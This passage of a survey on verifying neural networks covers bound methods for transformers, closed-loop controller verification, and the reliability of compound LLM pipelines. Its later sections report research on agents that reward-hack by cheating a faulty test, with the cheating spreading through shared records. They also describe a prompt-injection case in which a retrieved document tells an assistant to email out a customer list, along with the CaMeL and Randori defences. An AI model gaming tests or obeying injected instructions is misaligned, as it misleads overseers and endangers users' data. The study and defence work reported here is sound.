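Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the original planes, and values in between give a mixture. The BuFFeT program searches for the α values that give the best final result, much as alpha-beta-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. At q = k = 0 the limit is still 1 for every α, so the gain comes from tilting the plane to suit the rest of the calculation.

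BuFFeT was tested on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each of the 1,400 tasks measured the largest change to the vector of one word in a sentence that the verifier could prove harmless. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as CrownBaF. It certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as CrownBaF did with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. The advantage probably grows with depth because every layer adds slack that a better plane can reduce. These ratios only compare the two methods, so they do not show whether the certified changes are large enough to include even one synonym.

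The standard models in this test also used a simplified normalization that leaves out the variance, which removes the division. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have only two or three layers, and their designers also replaced layer normalization to make verification feasible.

Ataei's method bounds the products jointly by giving each one its own variable and requiring the matrix of all the products to be positive semidefinite, a condition that the actual products always meet. For q = x and k = −x, the matrix contains x², which cannot be negative, so the method gives the exact upper bound of 0 on qk, while a plane gives 1. A further constraint represents the exponential in softmax.

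He applied it to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. When each vector a head read could move by 1% of its length, the method overestimated the worst case by a median of about 10% of the output's actual range, whereas CROWN overestimated it by more than 200%. The new method was much slower, taking a median of 22 seconds per case when the head read five tokens and 382 seconds when it read thirteen, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN. Its guarantees also cover only one head at a time and changes to the vectors that head reads, so they do not yet bound how much changing a word can affect the model's answer.

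*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers next-token prediction by the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At a perturbation size of 0.002, its method certified 40% of 50 samples. But the method multiplies one of its error estimates by a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no failures in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence that the certificates are usually right, but it doesn't prove them, because the method's soundness still depends on the chosen factor.

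A strictly sound proof for the whole model would have to propagate bounds through every attention layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that these bounds often become too loose to be useful, and that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. It proposes giving each layer its own range of inputs and proving that the layer's outputs stay within the next layer's range, as CoVeNN does for image classifiers. This would stop the bounds from loosening unchecked across layers, but each range has to be wide enough to contain the previous layer's outputs. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the ranges Ladner and Althoff could work with were still about five times too small.

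### Texts of any length

All these methods start from a particular text. Guaranteeing a property for every text is a different problem, and theorists have studied how hard it is. They usually ask whether a model accepts any input at all, because many specifications reduce to that question. For example, to prove that a model never accepts a file with a field name that lacks a value, a verifier can check whether the model accepts any such file.

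Sälzer and colleagues proved this question undecidable for encoders that use a small ReLU network to adjust attention scores and whose position information includes a running total of all positions so far. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits used for arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. These encoders attend only to the highest-scoring tokens, but *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a proof that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention if the precision is finite but has no fixed limit.

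Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, asked the same question about state-space models. The table compares their results for diagonal models, a common class, with those for transformer encoders.

| Setting | Transformer encoders | State-space models |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, unlimited precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Any length, precision grows with the logarithm of length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
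| Limited length, cost measured against the limit itself | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Limited length, cost measured against the number of digits in the limit | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Any length, fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | PSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and the hardest of these provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists think PSPACE is the easier class, but nobody has proved it.

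The last row is closest to real computers and the most favourable to state-space models. With a fixed number of bits, a state-space model's running summary of the text has finitely many states. If the model accepts any text, it accepts one short enough that no state repeats, and a program can search for that text while storing only the current state. Transformers have no such summary because attention reads every earlier token. The comparison is inexact because the hardness result for transformers allows arbitrary position information. PSPACE-complete problems can also take far too long to solve in practice.

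State-space models can also require a verifier to bound the product of two varying numbers. At each step, a diagonal model multiplies its summary of the earlier tokens by a factor that can depend on the current token. In time-invariant models the factor is fixed, so this step is linear.

Recurrent networks show how slack in a verifier's bounds can build up over time. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested a small character-level GRU, a standard type of recurrent network, by changing the vector of one earlier character and measuring how large the change could be while provably leaving the prediction the same. On six samples, a fast method that carried its errors as plain intervals could not certify any change once the character was 128 or more places back. The network was apparently stable and the bounds too loose, because in a first run, a search within a radius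 of 10 found no change that altered the prediction when the character was eight or more places back. A slower, more precise method still certified changes of 0.042 to 0.115 at a distance of 1,024 characters, but took 135 seconds instead of 3. On a word-level GRU, this method needed much more computation to certify even a tenth as large a radius for a distant word as for an adjacent one, and it managed this for only some of the documents.

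A GRU applies the same weights at every step, so it is more repetitive than an ordinary transformer, but this repetition did not keep the bounds tight. Less uniformity does not necessarily make a model harder to verify, either. A hybrid that replaces some of its attention with time-invariant state-space blocks has more kinds of block, but it multiplies fewer pairs of input-dependent values.

### Size, operations and specifications

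A frontier model's size, its operations and the lack of a specification each make it hard to extend these results to a guarantee about the model.

Size is the most obvious reason transformers are hard to verify, but the kind of operation they use seems to matter too. The image classifier VGG-16 has slightly more parameters than GPT-2 small, yet alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, while none of the methods above gives a strictly sound proof about the predictions of GPT-2 small as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only one pixel to change.

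A longer text also gives a verifier more to handle. In each attention head of GPT-2 small, every token attends to itself and all earlier tokens, and each score is a sum of 64 products. Across the whole model, the scores alone require about 1.9 million products for a text of 20 tokens and about 4.6 billion for a text of 1,000 tokens, although the number of parameters is the same. This supports T1, the premise that verification takes more work as the amount an analyst must treat at once grows, as long as "amount" includes the input as well as the network.

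Developers can reduce the obstacle these operations pose by simplifying normalization, as the designers of the test models did, or by training for tight bounds. Ataei suggests including in the training objective a measure of how accurately his method can bound a head. Image classifiers trained to be verifiable lost accuracy, and transformers may too, but nobody has shown how much a frontier model would lose.

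Even with better bounds, verifiers would still need a specification. Researchers have certified that a small change to a word's vector leaves a review's label the same, or moves one head's output only slightly. People want to know whether a frontier model will help someone make a weapon, conceal a mistake from its user or insert a vulnerability into code. To verify such a property, somebody would have to define Φ, the set of conversations it covers, and Ψ, the set of acceptable answers. Defining Φ is the same problem as defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but here the output is also as hard to describe as the input.

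Local robustness is a poor property to verify in language models. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Those predictions are not robust, so no verifier could prove that they are. The change may also be harmless, because a sentence can often continue in several good ways, whereas a sentiment label should stay the same when a word is replaced with a synonym.

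Some useful specifications for language models are exact, such as requiring every output to follow a given file format or never contain a particular password. The main obstacles to verifying these are the model's size and the operations it uses. A proof would still have to cover the whole output, and a model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 1,000 times, adding each new token to its next input.

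## Verifying networks joined to controllers, physics and code

A neural network that controls a machine also runs many times, and its outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a steering command changes the car's position, which determines the next command. To verify such a system, an analyst has to combine the network with a model of the physics. Research on these systems therefore tests M1, the premise that each kind of part needs its own method and that the available tools cover few combinations.

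Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe such a system with a single rule. If x is the current state, such as the car's position and speed, then a short time δ later the state is

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e)·δ.

F(x) is how fast the state would change without control, u(x) is the network's command, B describes how the command acts on the state, and e is a disturbance such as wind. A specification can require the system to reach a goal from every starting state, to avoid unsafe states at every step, or both.

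### Following the possible states around the loop

The usual method is reachability analysis, which follows all possible states at once. It starts with the set of states the system might be in, such as every position within a metre of the lane's centre. A network verifier bounds the commands the network could give in those states. A second method then calculates where the physics could take the system under those commands, and the resulting set is the starting point for the next step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a version that alternates between the two methods and holds each command constant until the network gives the next one. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps analysed.

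Each set must contain every state the system could reach, and it usually also contains some that the system couldn't. The next step starts from this enlarged set, so the errors compound. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and at every step the network moves it 5% of the way back. The true distance is at most 0.95 metres after one step and about 8 centimetres after 50. But suppose the network verifier passes on only the range of possible corrections, which is −0.05 to 0.05 metres at the first step. The second method then has to allow for a car that is 1 metre out and moves another 0.05 metres the wrong way. The set grows by 5% per step, and after 50 steps it is about 11 times as wide as at the start.

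This error arises because the verifier passes only a range from the first method to the second, which loses the correction's dependence on the position. If the verifier instead passes on the formula −0.05x, the second method can add it to x and get the exact result, 0.95x. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early attempts to combine networks with models of their environment often had large errors of this general kind.

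Tools differ in how they keep such dependencies. According to Akinwande and colleagues, some, such as CORA, analyse the network with methods built for physical systems. The network and the physical system then share one representation, but the tool cannot use the best techniques for networks. Others, such as CROWN-Reach, use a specialised method for each part, which works for larger networks but requires reasoning across two representations. A third approach translates both parts into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This also gives them a shared representation, but it does not scale to large networks.

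Akinwande and colleagues instead bring the physics into the network verifier. Their tool, CLIPPER, puts linear bounds above and below the equations of motion, as verifiers do with a ReLU, and combines all the time steps into one large graph. The bounds can then reflect how a late state depends on an early one. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem on a unit in the controller or on the range of a state. The researchers report significant improvements over earlier tools, but the graph needs a copy of the controller for every step, so a controller with 192 units becomes 9,600 units over 50 steps. T1, the premise that effort grows with the amount an analyst must treat at once, therefore applies to the number of time steps as well as to the size of the controller.

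Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so dividing each of six variables into ten gives a million pieces. The FABRIC algorithm, from *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), is meant to ease this problem by combining the forward analysis with a backward analysis from a target set.

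For some properties, checking one step is enough. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers V, the system settles at the target. For the car, V(x) = x² works, because (0.95x)² is less than x² whenever x is not zero. The verifier analyses one pass around the loop, so no error can build up, much as an invariant lets an analyst check one pass of a looped transformer. The hard part is finding V, which researchers often train as a second network. They must also show that the system stays in the region where they checked V.

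### What the tools could do in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) did on 12 benchmarks. None of the benchmark networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle far larger networks, such as the image classifier VGG-16, when they check the network on its own.

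Comparing sizes makes closed-loop tools look weaker than they are, because they prove stronger properties than local robustness, which covers one decision near one input. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the tool must prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof covers 50 consecutive commands and a range of starting positions and speeds, and it directly concerns the risk of a collision.

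All four tools proved the cruise-control property in under four seconds. The table shows that other benchmarks were much harder. It leaves out immrax, which has results for only five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
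| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The quadrotor is a small drone that has to climb to a given height and stay there. It has 12 state variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour because it divided the starting states into 1,024 subsets and analysed each one. JuliaReach could prove that the drone would do this only after narrowing the range of each of the six uncertain starting values to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA took 33 seconds, perhaps because it represents the network and the physics in the same way. But CORA failed on the double pendulum, which the other two tools verified, so a shared representation does not always give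 better results.

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and differ only in training. One learned from single states and the other from sets of states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. As with image classifiers, training can matter more for verification than architecture.

Frequent commands make the compounding worse. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart by acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. If a set grew 5% per step, it would end up about 40 billion times as wide. CORA verified this benchmark only after cutting each starting range to 40% of its original width. The docking benchmark has simple physics and a shallow network, and simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set still grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues think the main difficulty is the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly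 on the distance between the two spacecraft.

#### A system that switches between networks

VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, is the clearest case for M1. It chooses among nine small networks according to its previous advice. It also works in discrete one-second steps, whereas the tools are built mainly for continuous motion. Neither JuliaReach nor CORA supports this combination, so their developers wrote custom algorithms. The analysis then took less than a second.

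But the tools simplified the problem. The pilot can often choose among three accelerations at each step, and the specification requires safety for every choice. The tools checked only a fixed rule, either always taking the middle acceleration or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved safety under the first rule, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation under the second. The original specification is therefore false for that aircraft.

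### Rewriting the mixture as one network

When tools can't handle a mixture of parts, researchers often rewrite it as a single network. Ladner and colleagues describe several examples from VNN-COMP.

The most drastic example is NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems. One of these applications is a learned index, which predicts where a database stores the record with a given key. The original index is a tree of networks, where the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers did not support this switching, or handled it awkwardly, so NN4Sys replaces the tree with a single larger network trained to do the whole job.

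A proof about the large network does not apply to the tree, because the two can make different errors. The replacement also discards the tree's structure, which could have simplified verification. If an analyst can show that a range of keys always leads to the same second-stage network, only that network needs checking for those keys.

Other benchmarks keep the original parts but fold more of the system into the network file:

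| Benchmark | What the combined network contains |
|---|---|
| ml4acopf | A network that predicts settings for a power grid, and the equations that check them |
| cGAN | An image generator, and a network that estimates the distance to the car in the image |
| LinearizeNN | An image generator that stands in for a camera, and an aircraft's taxiing controller |
| Dist shift | A generator that distorts handwritten digits, and a network that classifies them |
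| Cersyve | A controller, the system's dynamics, its constraints and a safety certificate |
| LSNC-ReLU | A drone's controller, a Lyapunov function, and a network that imitates the drone's physics |

Merging does no harm in itself if the combined network computes the same function as the separate parts. This is true of the power-grid benchmark, whose designers put the equations inside the network because the specification format had no sines or cosines. LSNC-ReLU instead uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's physics, so that a verifier only has to handle ReLUs. A proof of stability then applies to the approximation, and an analyst would also have to bound the approximation's error to extend the proof to the drone.

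The image generators substitute for the camera model that the taxiing network TaxiNet lacked. In LinearizeNN, a generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. The verifier can then consider every position in a range instead of every possible image, and the input has only four numbers. The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

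A small change in how a controller connects to the system it controls can reverse a verification result. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum benchmark, the controller gives a new command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the system meets its specification. Another tool, Immrax, can only analyse controllers that act continuously, and it found that the continuous version fails. Both results can be right because the tools analysed different systems.

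These conversions give network verifiers a single format, but the parts written in it can still be very different. Li and colleagues describe the format used by the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN as a computation graph, in which each node performs one elementary operation, such as an addition or a ReLU. The same graph can include a controller, the equations of motion and a Lyapunov function, and the verifier treats them alike whether an engineer wrote them or training produced them. The switch in NN4Sys caused trouble because it selects which computation runs next, an operation that is common in ordinary code but rare inside a network.

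### Specifications for several networks

The file format was part of the reason for merging networks. VNN-LIB, in which VNN-COMP writes its specifications, originally allowed only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) argues that merging networks to fit this format is unsatisfactory because it stops a verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and because the verified file is not one of the files that run in the finished product.

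Version 2.0 lets a specification refer to several networks and to values in their hidden layers. It can also declare two networks equal (the same file) or isomorphic (the same structure with different weights). Equal networks are useful for checking global robustness, which compares two runs of one network, and isomorphic networks are useful for checking that a network still behaves the same after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect that declaring this uniformity between parts of a system will make verification much more efficient, because a solver can reuse results from one network when it analyzes the other.

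Researchers adopted the format quickly. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track was available in version 2.0, and four in the extended track were available only in that version. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of them.

The new format could in principle describe the NN4Sys tree, with one condition for each branch, though the resulting problem might still be hard for a verifier to solve. It cannot directly describe most physical systems, because its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, and it has no way to represent time. ARCH-COMP still distributes its physical models as ordinary program functions and its specifications as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues would like a comparable standard for closed-loop systems.

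### Joining proofs about networks to proofs about programs

A different approach keeps the parts separate and connects their proofs. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, presents a language for doing this and uses it to prove that a simulated car stays on a road in a changing crosswind.

The road is 6 metres wide. The wind's speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position to within 0.25 metres. The controller is a small network that receives the current reading r and the previous one r′, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The proof uses this contract for the network:

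if r and r′ are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, then −1.25 < 2r − r′ + c < 1.25.

The expression in the middle predicts the car's next position. If the wind and steering didn't change, the car would repeat its last movement, r − r′, and end up at 2r − r′. Sensor errors can make this prediction wrong by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and the wind can add another metre. The car's true position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. A car on the road always gives readings within 3.25 metres, so the contract applies again at the next step. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

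Daggitt and colleagues proved the part about the car in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks it. Agda suits this kind of reasoning but not verifying networks. According to their paper, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside such a prover had a few hundred neurons. They therefore used Marabou, a network verifier, to prove that their network satisfies the contract.

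The two proofs use different units, which can cause mistakes. The contract is written in metres, but the network receives positions rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two kinds of proof. In Vehicle, an engineer writes the contract once in metres, along with the rescaling rule. Vehicle then produces the questions for Marabou and the matching statement for Agda. It can also turn the contract into a training objective, although training on that objective does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the contract.

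The gap can be more than a change of units. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no input that a network receives as 0 or 1. Specifications usually let the input take any value in between, because verification takes more computation when the cases are listed separately. The verifier may then fail to prove a true property because of an input such as 0.97, which has no meaning in the real system.

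Errors do not compound over time in Vehicle's proof, because the contract limits each step separately. The proof also keeps the original network and car model. But somebody had to find a contract strong enough for the car that the network could also satisfy. Daggitt and colleagues call their example a toy. Their verification method accepts only linear constraints, treats the network's arithmetic as exact, and does not easily apply to vision or language, where nobody has a suitable specification. Agda also accepts Marabou's result without rechecking it, and checks only that the network file has not changed since.

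Cordeiro and colleagues list five features that would make such proofs reliable, including precise definitions, proofs that a separate program can check, and a guarantee that covers the network as it actually runs. In 2025 no tool had all five, and alpha-beta-CROWN, the strongest verifier in competition, had none.

### Where M1 holds

M1 fairly describes the tools of 2026. They verify closed loops only with small networks, and an unusual combination such as VerticalCAS requires custom code. Some of these gaps are due more to missing software than to hard mathematics, since the custom code for VerticalCAS ran in under a second. AI-written verifiers should make such gaps easier to fill.

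The deeper problem is that tools lose precision when they pass results from one method to another. Using a common form of bound can reduce this loss, and linear bounds already work for many networks and much of physics. They fit ordinary code poorly, so contracts look more promising there than a common representation, if someone can find suitable ones.

M1 is also a weak argument for replacing a mixed controller with one end-to-end network. The replacement would remove the planner and the hand-written checks from the analysis, but an analyst would still have to model the car's physics and follow the same loop with a much larger network inside it.

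## Pipelines built from language models

Many applications of language models also mix learned parts with ordinary code. They are called compound AI systems, a name that comes from *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*, which Matei Zaharia, Omar Khattab and colleagues published on the Berkeley AI Research blog in February 2024. As quoted in *What I Read* (afairless, 2024), they argued that the best results increasingly came from "compound systems with multiple components, not just monolithic models". M2, the premise that guarantees for the parts do not together guarantee the whole, is especially plausible for these systems because their parts often exchange plain text.

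Suppose a manager asks an assistant how much the company's revenue in Spain grew last year. The assistant answers in four steps:

1. A search program retrieves passages from the company's documents.
2. A language model drafts an answer and writes a short program to calculate the growth rate.
3. An interpreter runs the program.
4. A reviewing model compares the draft with the passages and the result, then approves it or sends it back.

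Each step passes something to the next, and ordinary code can check some of it.

| What crosses the interface | What code can check | What code can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Each comes from a real document with the right date | They contain the figures the question needs |
| Program | It parses and opens only permitted files | It calculates the right quantity |
| Result | It is a number | It is the true growth rate |
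| Verdict | It is "approve" or "reject" | The reviewer judged correctly |

The middle column describes typed interfaces, which state the exact form data must take. Nothing enforces an instruction such as "use only the passages provided", even though it resembles a contract too, and nobody has defined precisely what would count as breaking it.

A typed interface can guarantee the format of a language model's output for every possible input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing any output that doesn't fit a given format. If the format allows only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer model will return one of those two words whatever its weights are, though it may return the wrong one.

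Format errors are common enough that checking for them with code is useful. *MASLab* (2025) examined an especially error-prone case, the AgentVerse system running on a small Qwen model. On a set of math problems, 57% of its failures came from output in the wrong format, which code can catch, and the other 43% were wrong answers.

### Adding up failure rates

Nobody can prove that the drafting model always answers correctly, but a tester can measure how often it fails. Suppose a pipeline has ten parts, and each fails at most 1% of the time when all the parts before it have worked correctly. In every failed run, some part fails first. Each part is the first to fail in at most 1% of runs, so the pipeline fails in at most 10 × 1% = 10% of runs.

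If each of a pipeline's ten parts fails on 1% of questions, the chance that at least one fails on a given question is at most 10%, whether or not the failures are independent. The chance is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10) if they are independent, and 1% if all ten parts always fail on the same questions. For a hundred parts the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing, and keeping it at 10% would require each part to fail at most 0.1% of the time. A pipeline that sends drafts back for revision makes more calls than it has parts, so its limit depends on the number of calls.

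The rule works only if each rate holds for the inputs that the other parts really send. Suppose the drafting model makes a mistake on 0.5% of plain-text passages and 10.5% of tables. If 5% of the passages it receives are tables, its overall rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%.

An engineer then installs a better search program, which finds more of the relevant figures and returns tables half the time. The drafting model's failure rate rises to 5.5%, although nobody has changed the model. If the other three parts each still fail 1% of the time, the limit for the whole assistant rises from 4% to 8.5%.

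A contract that covered every permitted input would still hold after this change. A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs, so it may not hold when the mix changes. Engineers can reduce the problem by measuring a separate rate for each kind of input. The drafting model's failure rate is then at most 10.5% for any mix of text and tables, which is a much weaker guarantee than 1%.

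### What goes wrong between agents

Some compound systems are teams of agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing actions and reading the results. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems of this kind on coding, mathematics and general tasks. From a close analysis of 150 recorded runs, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Their annotators agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 where 1 is perfect agreement. The full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated runs.

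Misalignment between agents is the group closest to what M2 predicts. The other two groups include faults that an engineer might fix without changing how the agents communicate. The models in the study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are also old, so the taxonomy is more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how common they are in 2026. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy, based only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, and describes it as a diagnostic tool rather than a guarantee.

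*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline for estimating a probability in which the later stages never checked whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance, and the estimate was far too confident. The revenue assistant could fail in the same way if the search found figures for the wrong year and the reviewer approved the resulting growth rate because the program ran without errors. The paper also reports that predicting the most likely kind of failure from a system's configuration looks feasible, at least at the level of detail it studied. That would make failures of the whole system more predictable than M2 suggests.

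#### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one the agents gave up.

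Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders, which wrote one module each. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor guide to its gap on the other.

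Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the problems they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task.

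The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the teams directly. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a safety lead, a coder with authority to change any module. It brought teams back to about the level of single agents in the sepsis task and, for all but one model, close to that level in the news task.

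In a team without the remedy, every module can do what the manager asked while the finished program still misses patients, as M2 predicts. But the manager had not made any coder responsible for catching those patients. A specification for the whole system and a lead agent responsible for meeting it provide part of what a contract would. They don't prove that the system meets the specification, since the lead is itself a language model and may overlook a problem.

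#### Cheating that spreads

What an agent reads from other agents can also change its behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

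The rule for adding up failure rates still holds when cheating spreads between agents, because a run already counts as a failure once one agent has cheated. But the spread undermines any design that relies on the other agents to outvote or correct the first one that cheats.

Other results in the study do break the rule, because cheating rose even though no earlier agent had done anything wrong. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. In another experiment, no agent cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail. A tester who measured the agents only under the conditions where they cheated least would have badly underestimated how often they cheated under the others.

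An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but this did not stop cheating from spreading. Other agents could still learn how to cheat from the record, and 34% of those who then saw a cheat there copied it, although nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected".

Limiting what agents pass on seems to reduce cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent continued the work and could read only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This somewhat supports Leventov's preference for compartments that communicate through narrow channels.

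Vaid's study is limited mainly because he planted the first cheat in most experiments and because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Neither his study nor Srinivasan and colleagues' provides much evidence about heterogeneity, because all nine agents in each sepsis team ran on the same model, as did all 256 agents in each of Vaid's largest networks. The results do show that interaction can change agents' behaviour even when they all run on the same model.

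### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs get firm guarantees by controlling the interfaces around a model, without proving anything about the model itself. Most of them aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a system will read. Suppose the revenue assistant can also send email. If it retrieves a document containing an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, the model may follow that instruction.

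CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against policies before every tool call.

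The document's hidden line can therefore reach only the quarantined model, which can't add a step to the plan. A policy can also require the recipient's address to come from the user. CaMeL restricts what untrusted text can influence, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, so if the document contains a false revenue figure, the assistant may still report it.

The planner has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any of it. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it therefore needs a full description of each tool's output format, which standard benchmarks didn't include. Writing these descriptions is a small, one-time job, but the design needs typed interfaces to work well.

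#### What a proof adds

CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every forbidden flow of information, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies flows that the labels miss. In one example, a program sets a flag to "rich" and resets it unless the account balance is above some threshold. If the balance is high, the program skips the reset, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, even though the flag now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL then lets the program send an email that depends on the flag. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that CaMeL's plans are written in a subset of Python, whose features make the plans difficult to analyze before they run.

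Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, in a small programming language designed for such proofs. They proved a property called noninterference. For secrets, this means that changing the secret data can't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees. The guarantee does not cover what an outsider could learn from whether the program finishes. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, and the proofs apply to the interpreter that actually calls the language model. They treated the model as a source of random text with any probabilities, so the proofs hold regardless of the model's size or training.

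The researchers tested both systems on sixteen banking tasks, each repeated three times, and on versions of the same tasks with injected attacks. The table gives results for two models and leaves out the attacked runs of CaMeL that did not finish.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 71% | 5 of 622 |
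| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
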